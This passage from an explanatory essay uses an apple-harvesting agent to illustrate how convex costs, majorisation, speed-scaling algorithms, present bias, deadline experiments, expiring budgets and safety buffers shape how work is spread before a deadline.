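The shortest string also has the smallest sum of squares, even though length penalises a steep slope much less severely than a square does. Overgaard (2017) proves this in *On the Taut String Interpretation of the One-dimensional Rudin-Osher-Fatemi Model*, a paper on removing noise from signals, and remarks that the equivalence is intuitive from experience with rubber bands but still needs a proof. The agreement extends well beyond these two measures.

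### One schedule for every convex cost

Veinott (1971), in *Least d-Majorized Network Flows with Inventory and Statistical Applications*, proved that a single schedule minimises every cost in a very broad class at once. The class depends on a way of comparing schedules called majorisation. Sort the days of each schedule from busiest to idlest. One schedule majorises another if both have the same total and, for every $k$, its $k$ busiest days add up to at least as much as the other's. Here are these sums for the schedules produced by the one-step rules and for two apples a day:

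| Schedule | Busiest day | Busiest 2 | Busiest 3 | Busiest 4 | Busiest 5 | Busiest 6 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA or SED | 6 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sum without scaling | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Sum with scaling | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Two a day | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |

No number in the table is larger than the one above it, so each schedule majorises all those below it. A cost function is Schur-convex if it assigns each schedule a cost at least as high as that of any schedule it majorises. The sum of any convex daily cost is Schur-convex, and so are the largest daily harvest and the total of the three busiest days. All of these measures therefore rank the rows in the same order, apart from ties, so using squares to compare the rules did not affect the ranking.

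Measures can still rank other schedules differently. Compare 5, 5, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 with 6, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0. The first has the smaller maximum, but the second has the smaller sum of squares (52 against 58). By Veinott's theorem, however, every schedule that respects the limits majorises the one given by the taut string, so the taut-string schedule is at least as good as any other on every Schur-convex measure. This least majorised schedule is unique, and an agent can find it by minimising the sum of squares.

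The theorem also covers whole-number schedules. It handles days of different lengths by weighting them (the "d" in the title refers to these weights), so a day half as long gets half the harvest.

The proof is short for a week without intermediate requirements. Any schedule averages two apples a day over the whole week, so its $k$ busiest days average at least two and total at least $2k$. Two apples every day gives exactly $2k$ over any $k$ days.

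With limits, it takes a little more work. Let $\tau_k$ be the taut string's harvest on day $k$ and $u_k$ the harvest of any other permitted schedule. Let $D_k$ be the other schedule's running total after day $k$ minus the string's. Take any convex daily cost $\varphi$ with slope $\varphi'$. Since a convex curve lies on or above its tangents,

$$\sum_k\varphi(u_k)-\sum_k\varphi(\tau_k)\;\ge\;\sum_k\varphi'(\tau_k)(u_k-\tau_k)=\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}D_k\big[\varphi'(\tau_k)-\varphi'(\tau_{k+1})\big].$$

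The equality only rearranges the sum, using the fact that both schedules start at zero and end at the same total. Now consider the terms on the right:

- If the string's pace stays the same after day $k$, the bracket is zero.
- If the pace falls, the bracket is at least zero. The string is touching the lower limit, so the other schedule can't be below it and $D_k\ge0$.
- If the pace rises, the bracket is at most zero. The string is touching the upper limit, so $D_k\le0$.

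No term is negative, so no permitted schedule costs less than the taut string. For example, with nine apples due by day 3, the only remaining term is $D_3[\varphi'(3)-\varphi'(1.25)]$, and $D_3$ can't be negative because every permitted schedule has at least nine apples by then. The argument works for every convex $\varphi$. A theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya extends the result from sums of convex costs to all Schur-convex costs.

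Meroi and colleagues instead start from an earlier result that a least majorised schedule exists. They then observe that the length of the string is a Schur-convex cost, so the least majorised schedule must have the shortest string, which is unique.

A designer who wants to keep an AI agent away from extreme actions may not know how to measure extremity. The harm from an action might grow with the square of its size, or with the tenth power, or depend only on the largest action of the week. If the harm is convex and works the same way every day, the designer can let the agent minimise the sum of squares without finding out which measure is right.

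Minimising only the largest action would be a worse choice. With nine apples due by day 3, the largest daily harvest has to be at least three, so harvesting 1.25 apples on each of the last four days scores the same as harvesting 3, 2, 0 and 0.

The condition that every day works the same way is restrictive, and without it the best schedule can depend on how cost is measured. In the example with two rainy days, squared costs led to harvests of 2.33 apples on dry days and 1.17 on rainy ones. If the cost is instead the fourth power of the harvest, again doubled by rain, the best harvests are about 2.13 and 1.69.

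Ships have the same difficulty. Vidal and colleagues describe a smoothing algorithm that finds the speeds that use the least fuel when one fuel function applies to the whole voyage. They consider this assumption unrealistic, since fuel use also depends on weather, current, water depth and load.

Whether one schedule is best by every measure also depends on which schedules are permitted. Limits on running totals are fine, but in their history of the subject in *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II*, Frank and Murota (2018) warn that a convex set may have no least majorised element. *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra* (2022) identifies which sets have one and notes that such solutions generally do not exist. For instance, if an agent could choose only between 5, 5, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 6, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, neither would be best by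 every measure.

Finally, the cost has to apply to the right quantity. Vidal and colleagues mention early work by Bellman and others on workforce planning, where the cost comes from *changes* in the number of workers. If abrupt changes of pace make the apple agent dangerous, and it starts from rest, minimising the sum of the squared day-to-day changes gives harvests of 0.7, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8. The agent builds up gradually because starting at two apples on the first morning would be too sudden.

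### Jobs with their own start dates and deadlines

Often an agent has several jobs, and some can't start right away. Yao, Demers and Shenker (1995) studied this problem for processors in *A Scheduling Model for Reduced CPU Energy*. A processor that runs more slowly can use a lower voltage, and its power is a convex function of its speed. If power grows with the square of speed, for example, running at half speed takes twice as long but uses half the energy.

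Each job in their model has an arrival time, a deadline and a required number of processor cycles. The processor may interrupt a job and return to it later, and has to finish all jobs on time with as little energy as possible. The solution uses the *intensity* of an interval $I$, which measures how crowded it is:

$$g(I)=\frac{\text{work of all jobs that must start and finish within } I}{\text{length of } I}.$$

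The average speed during $I$ can't be lower than $g(I)$, and because power is convex, the cheapest way to reach a given average is to run at constant speed. The algorithm builds the schedule from the most crowded interval down:

1. Find the interval with the highest intensity, called the critical interval. It is enough to check intervals that begin at some job's arrival and end at some job's deadline.
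2. Run the jobs that belong entirely to this interval at a constant speed equal to the intensity, always choosing the one with the earliest deadline. Run no other job during this time.
3. Remove these jobs, cut the interval out of the timeline and close the gap. The time available to the other jobs shrinks accordingly.
4. Repeat until no jobs are left.

Suppose the fourteen apples come from three orchards. The first has four apples and is open all week, the second has six and is open only on days 3 and 4, and the third has four and is open from day 4 to day 6. The intensity is 6/2 = 3 for days 3 and 4, 10/4 = 2.5 for days 3 to 6, and 14/7 = 2 for the whole week. Days 3 and 4 have the highest intensity, so the agent fixes a pace of three apples a day for those days and removes them from the problem.

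The third orchard's four apples now have only days 5 and 6 left, so they require two a day. This is more than the 1.6 a day needed to spread all eight remaining apples over the five remaining days, so the agent fixes a pace of two for days 5 and 6. The first orchard's apples go to days 1, 2 and 7, at 1⅓ a day. The schedule for days 1 to 7 is 1⅓, 1⅓, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1⅓.

Starting with the most crowded interval makes sense because its jobs can't move out of it, and no other job should move in, since every other job can run at some other time using less energy. Yao and colleagues state as a theorem that any optimal schedule runs at its maximum speed throughout the critical interval, and that this speed equals the interval's intensity.

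The string method limits only the running total, so it would miss the problem in this example. Two apples a day satisfies every limit on the total, but it leaves only four harvests for the six apples available on days 3 and 4. The two methods agree if all the work is available from the start. For example, with nine apples due by day 3 and five more by day 7, the most crowded interval is the first three days, and the algorithm again gives three apples a day for those days and then 1.25 a day.

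The algorithm produces the same schedule for any convex power function, so the processor's designer doesn't need to know exactly how fast power rises with speed, just as the apple agent's designer doesn't need the exact measure of harm. However, the algorithm needs the full list of jobs in advance, so an agent that learns of jobs only as they arrive can't run it.

### When the work comes in whole tasks

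So far the agent has been able to divide its work freely, or at least apple by apple. A project manager who has to finish a building by a certain date usually has to schedule whole tasks of different lengths, some of which have to wait for others. The manager can shift tasks within the time available to keep demand for workers or machines as even as possible, which is called resource levelling.

Suppose a project has five tasks that last 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 days. Each needs one worker without interruption, and the deadline is in nine days. Two workers are enough if one does the tasks of 5 and 4 days and the other does the rest. If the tasks instead last 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2 days, the total is still 18 days, but no combination of even numbers adds up to nine, so the manager has to bring in a third worker for a while. The average workload is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how many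 workers are needed.

With many tasks, the manager would have to split the lengths into two equal groups, a well-known hard problem. *Resource Leveling* (2024) shows more generally that levelling problems are at least as hard as the corresponding problems of assigning jobs to machines. Levelling tasks of different lengths for two workers is therefore NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of tasks. An agent with many indivisible tasks may have to accept an approximately even schedule.

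### When the cost is not convex

If every apple costs the same, all schedules for fourteen apples have the same total cost, so any small additional consideration can decide the timing. With a tiny storage cost, the best schedule is 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6, and with a tiny reward for each day that an apple arrives early, it is 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0. A farsighted agent with linear costs can therefore choose the same extreme schedules that the one-step scores produced.

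Set-up costs favour working on fewer days. Suppose that walking to the orchard costs 12 units, however many apples the agent picks, and that picking $n$ apples in a day still costs $n^2$. Working on $k$ days costs $12k+196/k$ in total. This is 112 for seven days, 97 for four and about 101 for three, so the agent should harvest 3.5 apples on each of four days and stay at home on the other three.

When each additional apple takes less effort than the one before (economies of scale), the schedule with the least total effort uses as few days as possible, with six apples on each of two days and two on a third. Such problems can also be much harder to solve. Vidal and colleagues note that production planning with concave costs and capacity limits is NP-hard in general, whereas the linear and convex versions are tractable but apply to fewer real cases.

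Economists have argued about how common convex costs are. A firm with convex costs should smooth its production, so production may vary less than sales. *Production-planning horizon, production smoothing, and convexity of the cost functions* recounts how Blinder questioned in 1986 whether this model could explain the data, and how other researchers responded with evidence that costs are not convex. The paper argues that the shape of the cost function depends on the length of time considered.

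The same question arises for an agent's harms. A designer who adds up squares is assuming that one harvest of six apples is three times as bad as three harvests of two, and needs some reason to believe that large actions are worse in this way.

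## Why do people and organisations leave effort until the deadline?

Many people and organisations leave much of their work until near the deadline, even when they could spread it evenly. Students write term papers in the last few nights, and government offices sign a large share of their contracts in the last week of the budget year. Some of this delay is sensible or at least deliberate, but people also put off work for longer than they want to. *Read This Paper Later* (Fischer, 1999) cites a survey of American students by Solomon and Rothblum in which 46% nearly always or always procrastinated on term papers, and 65% wanted to procrastinate less on them.

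Economists have two main explanations for why people work more as a deadline approaches. One is consistent discounting, which means the weight people give a cost falls at a constant rate the further away it is. The other is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens today. Both can produce similar schedules, but only present bias explains why people fail to stick to their own plans.

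### Caring less about later costs

Fischer treats free time as a resource that runs out, like the ore in a mine. A student with ten days to write a forty-hour paper has 200 hours left for everything else to spread across those days. In the model, each extra hour of leisure in a day is worth less than the one before, and the student multiplies the value of leisure by a discount factor $\delta$ for each day of waiting. Under the best plan, the student therefore works more each day until the deadline.

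For the apples, the agent minimises the discounted sum of squares $\sum_t \delta^{\,t-1}a_t^2$. The best plan again equalises the marginal costs, this time after discounting, which requires

$$a_{t+1}=\frac{a_t}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.8$ the harvest rises by a quarter each day. The schedule is 0.93, 1.16, 1.45, 1.81, 2.27, 2.83 and 3.54 apples, with a sum of squares of 33.3 instead of 28. The agent accepts the higher sum because much of it comes late in the week, when it counts for less.

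This agent has what economists call time-consistent preferences, meaning that the plan that looked best on day 1 still looks best later. On day 2 it has 13.07 apples left, and if it makes a new plan for the remaining six days, it again decides to harvest 1.16 that day. This is because any two neighbouring days have the same relative weight whenever the agent compares them.

But people would have to be extremely impatient for discounting alone to cause serious procrastination. In Fischer's model, the percentage by which leisure shrinks each day is roughly the daily discount rate times a measure of how willing the student is to accept uneven leisure. Studies of consumption usually put this measure at one or less, so for leisure to shrink by even 1% a day, the discount rate must be at least 1% a day, which Fischer converts to nearly 3,800% a year. The higher estimates from actual behaviour,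 such as purchases of household appliances, are around 300% a year.

Even these rates hardly affect the apple schedule. At 1% a day, the agent's daily harvest rises only from 1.94 to 2.06 apples over the week. At 300% a year, an agent with squared costs and a ten-week deadline would work about 30% more on the last day than on the first, which is far short of an all-nighter.

Fischer offers several ways to reconcile the model with more ordinary discount rates. If the work is unpleasant, the student has more reason to postpone it. If starting the paper takes a fixed amount of effort, such as overcoming the feeling of being overwhelmed, the student may put off starting and then have to work harder. Other assignments with earlier deadlines can also delay the paper, and 61% of the students in the survey said they procrastinated because they had too many other things to do. These reasons can make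 late work rational, but they don't explain why most of the students wanted to behave differently next time.

### Giving extra weight to today

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most people tend to put the work off, even though this means an extra hour of work.

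In the simplest model of this, a person adds today's effort to $b$ times all later effort, where $b$ is less than one. (O'Donoghue and Rabin write $\beta$ for this weight and also allow for ordinary discounting.) In February both dates are in the future, so $b$ applies to both and doesn't affect the choice. On 1 April it applies only to the eight hours, which feel like four if $b=0.5$, so the person waits.

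How long a present-biased person delays depends on whether they expect to be biased in the future too. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare three people who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one is 3, 5, 8 and then 13. One person has no present bias, and the other two have $b=0.5$.

- The person without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses only the mediocre film.
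- The biased person who doesn't foresee the bias compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and decides to wait. On the second Saturday the comparison is 5 with half of 8, and on the third it is 8 with half of 13. Each time the person sincerely plans to write the report the next week, and ends up missing the best film.
- The biased person who does foresee it knows that waiting on the second Saturday would mean waiting on the third as well. The real choice on the second Saturday is therefore between 5 and half of 13, so the person writes the report then. Knowing this in advance, the person can safely watch the first film.

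Foresight therefore reduces the delay in this example but doesn't remove it. It can even make someone work too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student would do best to write a paper on Saturday but knows that by then Sunday will look more attractive. The student writes a worse paper on Friday night to avoid putting it off until Sunday.

Even a very small bias can do a lot of harm to someone who doesn't foresee it, because they may postpone the task again and again, and the small harm from each delay can add up.

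### How present bias leads to the one-step schedules

The film example has a single task that the person does all at once. The apple agent can divide its work, so the bias affects how much it does each day. Suppose it has $n$ days left and $R$ apples to go, uses squared costs, and expects to spread the remaining work evenly from tomorrow. It then minimises

$$a^2+b\,\frac{(R-a)^2}{n-1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{bR}{n-1+b}.$$

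With $b=1$, the agent keeps the even pace, $R/n$. With $b=0.5$, it harvests 1.08 apples on day 1 and plans to harvest 2.15 on each of the other six days. On day 2 it replans and harvests only 1.17. By the last day it still has 4.77 apples to harvest. The squares of the daily harvests sum to 29.0 in the day 1 plan and 38.2 in the actual week.

The table shows the schedules for different values of $b$, with the limit of six apples a day. The agent makes a new plan each morning and doesn't foresee that it will do so again.

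| Weight on later costs, $b$ | Harvest, days 1 to 7 | Largest harvest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 6 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.33, 0.42, 0.75, 6, 6 | 6 | 73.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.08, 1.17, 1.31, 1.49, 1.79, 2.39, 4.77 | 4.77 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 28 |
| 2 | 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Very large | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 76 |

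The first row is the schedule of the agent that minimises SED, the one-step score for extreme actions, and the last row is that of the agent that minimises SEA. The first agent therefore behaves like a person with an extreme present bias, and the second has the opposite bias.

Both sums of SEA and SED fit the same formula if $b$ changes from day to day. The sum with scaling corresponds to $b=1/(n-1)$, which is 1/6 on day 1, and the sum without scaling corresponds to $b=n-1$, which is 6 on day 1.

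Present bias also produces a different pattern from consistent discounting. With consistent discounting ($\delta=0.8$), the harvest grows by 25% every day. With present bias ($b=0.5$), it grows by 9% from day 1 to day 2 but doubles from day 6 to day 7. Present bias can therefore cause a rush at the end without discounting between later days, which avoids Fischer's problem with absurd annual discount rates. In a companion paper, *Read This Paper Even Later*, Fischer applied such preferences to divisible tasks and found that they made procrastination worse even for people who correctly predict their own behaviour.

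The same happens to the apple agent. If it has $b=0.5$ and foresees what it will do on later days, it harvests 1.30, 1.37, 1.47, 1.60, 1.79, 2.15 and 4.31 apples. (These figures come from working backwards from the last day, using the cost-to-go of the agent's actual later harvests instead of an even pace.) Foresight lowers the sum of squares from 38.2 to 34.7, which removes only about a third of the excess over the even-pace value of 28.

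This agent would prefer a binding rule of two apples a day to the schedule it expects to follow. On day 1, it puts the total burden of its expected schedule at 18.2 (1.30² plus half the sum of all later squares). By the same biased measure, the burden under the rule is only 16 (4 + 12). A consistent discounter would gain nothing from such a rule, since it already follows the plan it likes best. Economists therefore look for people who choose binding deadlines as evidence of present bias.

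### Do people want deadlines, and do deadlines help?

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, let 51 professionals on a course at MIT choose their own deadlines for three short papers. The deadlines were binding, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. Choosing the last day of the course for all three papers was the safest option, because they could still hand in papers early and the instructor gave no feedback before the end. Only 27% did so. The average deadlines were about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

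In a pilot study, students with only one paper to write also set themselves an early deadline, on average almost 42 days before the end, so a preference for evenly spaced work may not fully explain such choices.

Another 48 professionals on the course had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them. They got better grades than the other section on the papers (88.8 against 85.7) and on a final project due on the last day (86 against 77). This is weak evidence about deadlines, because the researchers assigned each rule to a whole section, so other differences between the two sections could have affected the grades.

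The second study was a randomised experiment in which 60 students had three weeks to proofread three dull, meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day of delay. Students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those who chose their own deadlines came second, and those with a single deadline at the end came last. The students with weekly deadlines also reported spending more time on the task (84 minutes, against 51 for those with a single deadline) and enjoyed it least.

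If these results were right, the late rush did harm, and people who could set their own deadlines only partly protected themselves from it. This fits the idea that people have a present bias which they only partly foresee.

However, the proofreading result did not replicate. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment with 124 participants and doubled the payments. Most participants who could choose their deadlines again set early ones, but the type of deadline had no significant effect on errors found, delays or earnings. The F-statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them, were between 0.18 and 0.35, and significance required about 3.07. A similar experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave virtually the same result. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original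 study, published the replication in 2026.

Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the materials because the original researchers no longer had the instructions. Participants in the replication worked on a computer instead of on paper, and many didn't hand in all three texts, whereas the original paper reports no dropouts. These differences might matter, but the new sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects of the original size. Hyndman and Bisin also point out that the earnings in the original paper don't match its payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money. The replication is the stronger evidence, though it can't rule out a small benefit.

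### When students start too late to finish

In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2014) had students alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 meaningless words. Some had a week to finish one list for $20, and others had two weeks to finish three lists for $15 each. Students had to finish each list within two hours of opening it, so they couldn't spread the work on a single list over several days.

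With three lists, students without intermediate deadlines completed 47.0% of the tasks, compared with 40.6% for those with evenly spaced deadlines and 36.8% for those who could set their own. The difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. With one list, the students who could set their own deadline did better (57.1% against 45.6%), but this difference may well be due to chance.

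Bisin and Hyndman also estimated how biased the students were. They used survey answers to judge which students were likely to be present-biased, then fitted a model in which each student waits until the work is a small enough burden. For the single list, the estimate of $b$ for the biased students was 0.23. It rose to 0.62 when they used the time of the first attempt instead of the time of completion. For three lists the estimate was 1.00, which means no bias. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks may prompt people to make a plan and stick to it.

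The jump from 0.23 to 0.62 shows that a researcher could easily mistake other behaviour for present bias. Many students tried the task, found it harder than expected and gave up. Before the experiment, students put their chances of finishing all the work at between 83% and 91% on average, depending on the group, far above what they achieved. Such overconfidence can lead a student to start late even if they are not impatient.

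Students who opened a list a few hours before its deadline completed it less than half of the time, compared with at least 70% for those who started a week or more ahead. Starting late probably caused some of this gap, because it leaves less time for another attempt. But busy or uninterested students may have been more likely both to start late and to give up.

### Budgets that expire

Organisations often rush at the end for a different reason. An agency that loses any unspent money at the end of the year has something close to a bounded target, since it can't exceed its budget and gains nothing by spending less. If it doesn't know what it will need later in the year, it makes sense to hold some money back. By the last week there is nothing left to save for, so it spends the rest.

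Liebman and Mahoney studied 14.6 million contracts that US federal agencies signed between 2004 and 2009. According to *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the agencies did 8.7% of their spending in the last week of the budget year, compared with 1.9% if they had spent at an even pace.

Projects begun during this surge were rated poorly more often than others. The timing alone would not make them worse, since a good computer system is just as useful if the agency orders it in September. Liebman and Mahoney had quality ratings for 686 large IT projects, worth $130 billion in total. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) reports that 25.8% of the projects that began in the last week received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.0% of the others. Liebman and Mahoney's estimates of how much more likely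 a low rating was in the last week range from about two to six times.

The ratings came from the agencies' own chief information officers, and they don't show why the late projects were worse. Officials may have written poor contracts in a hurry, or they may have done their best projects first and spent the leftover money on weaker ones. In the second case the money is still partly wasted, but working faster or more carefully in the last week wouldn't help. Liebman and Mahoney's definition of waste covers this case, since it includes an agency using up its funds “even if the marginal value is below the social costs”, as *Chicago Policy Review* puts it.

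The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because it may carry over up to 4% of its annual funds for IT and related projects. It made 9.3% of its other purchases in the last week of the year, a share similar to that of other agencies, but only 3.4% of its IT purchases. Impatience or present bias among officials would probably cause a rush in both kinds of spending. The rule about expiring money explains the difference better, although IT purchases might differ in other ways too. The department's only last-week IT project had the highest rating of its fifteen, but one project is very weak evidence.

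Liebman and Mahoney's model suggests that if agencies could carry unspent money over, Congress could give them 87 cents for every dollar it gives now and get the same value. Allowing carryover only half of the time, or only for three months, would still bring 90% of the benefit. Softening the deadline may help such agencies more than telling them to plan better.

### Quotas and bonuses

Sales staff also have targets and deadlines, and their pay often rises faster once their sales pass a certain amount. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Oyer could separate this pattern from ordinary seasonal changes because firms' financial years don't all end in the same month. The pattern is consistent with staff responding to pay that depends on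 annual results, but total sales can't show whether they worked harder at the end of the year or just persuaded customers to buy a few weeks earlier. If they only brought January sales forward to December, the firm may have lost very little.

*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) found clearer harm at a large business software vendor whose commission rate rose with the amount sold. If a salesperson earns 5% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that, two million-dollar deals earn $100,000 in commission if they close in different quarters and $150,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson can offer one customer a discount to sign in the same quarter as the other, and the vendor pays for most of the discount.

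Larkin found that the vendor's staff accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. This mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. An accelerating commission pays more for bunched sales than for evenly spread ones, so even a salesperson with no discounting or present bias would bunch them. Economies of scale give the apple agent the same reason to bunch its harvests.

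Soviet factories were notorious for "storming" (*shturmovshchina*), a frantic rush at the end of the month to meet the production plan, often followed by a slow start to the next month. Factories earned bonuses for meeting the plan. Goods made in the last days of the month were of such poor quality that many buyers tried to avoid them. But shortages also caused storming. Materials and parts often arrived late, so even a manager with perfect self-control could not always have kept an even pace.

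### What intermediate deadlines achieve and cost

Suppose the apple agent has $b=0.5$, doesn't foresee its bias, and has to collect at least eight of its fourteen apples by the end of day 4. It harvests 1.14, 1.37, 1.83 and 3.66 apples in the first four days, and 1.20, 1.60 and 3.20 in the last three. There are two small rushes instead of one large one. The largest harvest falls from 4.77 to 3.66. The sum of squares falls from 38.2 to 34.1, which is slightly lower than with perfect foresight and no extra deadline.

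Fischer finds a similar pattern for consistent discounters. If the first deadline comes earlier than the student would have chosen, work rises until that deadline, drops, and rises again before the second. If the student would have finished the first part by then anyway, the deadline changes nothing.

More deadlines would even out the pace further, and a quota of two apples every day would remove the effect of the bias. But the quota would also stop the agent from waiting for a better day. In the example with two rainy days, it raised the total cost from 32.7 to 36. The quota only hurts an unbiased agent, but it may still be worth having for a biased one.

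The experiments suggest that people often lose more from interim deadlines than they gain. The experiment closest to the apple example is by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), which Hyndman and Bisin describe. Participants received $95 if they studied for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks, and nothing otherwise. One group had to complete about twelve hours in each of the first four weeks, while the other could divide the hours as they liked. About 40% of the group with weekly requirements reached the total, compared with over 60% of those who had only the final deadline.

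Bisin and Hyndman's word-list experiment suggests one reason. Students with an intermediate deadline started earlier in the two weeks than the others, but much closer to their own deadline. They therefore had less time to recover from a failed attempt, and they lost the payment for a list if they missed its deadline. A softer rule, such as a small penalty for each day of delay, would have let them finish late.

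Some older classroom studies are more favourable to deadlines. Fischer cites one by Wesp (1986), in which students with daily quizzes finished their coursework faster and got better grades than those who chose when to take the quizzes. Lamwers and Jazwinski (1989) compared four ways of running a self-paced course. Close supervision by the instructor, with an agreed pace, reduced procrastination the most but took the most administrative work. Quizzes and supervision also give students feedback and practice, so the deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

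An intermediate deadline can also shift the delay to another task. In Fischer's model, a student with several assignments works first on the one with the nearest deadline. A teacher who divides an essay into four parts with separate deadlines may therefore get it on time, while the student puts off work for other teachers.

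## How much slack should be kept for delays and surprises?

A plan that uses every day until the deadline has no room for a lost day. An agent can make room by planning to finish a little early, and this slack is called a buffer. To create it, the agent has to work faster at the start. The apple agent needs to work only slightly faster to plan on finishing one day early, and this removes most of the risk of missing the target.

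### A week in which harvests can fail

Suppose each day's harvest fails independently with probability 0.1, perhaps because of a storm. When a harvest fails, the agent gets nothing that day and makes a new plan the next morning. It can harvest fractions of an apple, but no more than six apples a day.

An agent that minimises SED, the one-step score for extreme actions, leaves all its harvesting to the last three days. All three harvests must then succeed, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that minimises SEA, the score for leaving much to do, starts at once and needs any three successful days out of seven, so it reaches the target with probability 0.9998. No agent can do better, because fourteen apples take at least three successful harvests.

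An agent with an even pace always has something left to harvest on the last day, so its chance of success is at most 0.9. If it loses an earlier day, it has to raise its daily pace by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of days left, including the lost one. The target becomes unreachable before the last day only if the required pace exceeds six, which happens in about 0.6% of weeks. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.994 ≈ 0.895.

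The agent could instead aim to finish by the end of day 6 and use day 7 only if something is left over. The table also includes an agent that aims to finish two days early. The last column gives the chance that the agent must attempt a harvest of six at least once.

| Rule | Harvest if nothing fails | Sum of squares | Reaches the target | Has a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 | 72.9% | 100% |
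| Even pace | 2 a day for seven days | 28 | 89.5% | 1.3% |
| Even pace, one day early | 2.33 a day for six days | 32.7 | 98.6% | 2.0% |
| Even pace, two days early | 2.8 a day for five days | 39.2 | 99.8% | 2.8% |
| SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 | 99.98% | 100% |

The first day of buffer cuts the risk of failure from 10.5% to 1.4% and adds less than 5 to the sum of squares. The second day adds more to the sum and can only reduce the remaining 1.4%. Harvesting at full speed from the start is almost no safer than keeping a two-day buffer, and it makes extreme actions certain.

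A general bound on the price of a buffer comes from research on processors that can change their speed. Bamas, Maggiori and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Augmented Energy Minimization via Speed Scaling*, consider jobs that all have equally long time windows and a processor whose power grows with speed to the power $\alpha$. If every job has to finish in a fraction $1-\delta$ of its window, the lowest possible energy use rises by a factor of at most

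$$\frac{1}{(1-\delta)^{\alpha-1}}.$$

If harm grows with the square of an action's size, keeping one day out of seven as a buffer multiplies total harm by 7/6, from 28 to 32.7. If harm grows with the cube, the same buffer adds 36%, so a buffer adds more harm when harm rises steeply with the size of an action.

If the agent in the table loses a day, it speeds up to keep its buffer and still finish on day 6. It could instead continue at 2.33 apples a day, use the buffer to cover the lost day, and speed up only when that pace is no longer enough. It would then reach the target in 94.8% of weeks and need a day at the limit in only 0.6%. Which is better depends on how bad a missed target is compared with an extreme action.

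These figures assume that the failures are independent. If storms tend to last several days, a one-day buffer protects the agent less.

### When an agent can plan on averages

Uncertainty does not always call for a buffer. Suppose that no harvest fails, but the number of apples in the store changes each night by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of one apple. Suppose also that each day's effort is the square of the number of apples harvested, and that there is no daily limit. The agent should then follow the same rule as it would without these surprises: each morning, divide the apples still needed by the days left, and harvest that many. The expected total effort rises from 28 to 30.45, but no other rule does better.

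To see why, suppose the agent has $x$ apples to go after today's harvest and $m$ days left, and the overnight surprise is $\varepsilon$. The cost-to-go is then

$$\frac{(x+\varepsilon)^2}{m}=\frac{x^2}{m}+\frac{2x\varepsilon}{m}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{m}.$$

The middle term is zero on average. The last term makes the outcome worse, but by the same amount whatever the agent harvests today, so it can't affect the choice.

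When costs are quadratic and the next state depends linearly on the current state and the action, a planner can forecast the unknown quantities and optimise as if the forecasts were certain. Economists call this certainty equivalence, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* credits the result to Simon (1956) and Theil (1957). In the lecture's numerical check, the best rule stays the same as the noise increases, but the expected loss grows with the variance of the noise. Hansen and Sargent show in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* that a similar separation holds for a planner who distrusts the model, with only the forecasts changing.

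Failed harvests don't fit these conditions, because the number of apples the agent loses depends on how many it tried to harvest. Suppose each attempt adds a penalty equal to the square of its size, even if it fails, and any shortfall at the end of the week adds 100 times its square. The daily limit plays no role in this example. A planner that works with averages treats every harvest as if it delivered 90% of the attempt, so it starts by attempting 2.22 apples. The best plan starts with 2.87 and, if nothing fails, continues with 2.77, 2.65, 2.46, 2.09, 1.05 and 0.10. It leaves the last day almost free without an explicit rule to keep a buffer, because a failure that day would be too late to repair.

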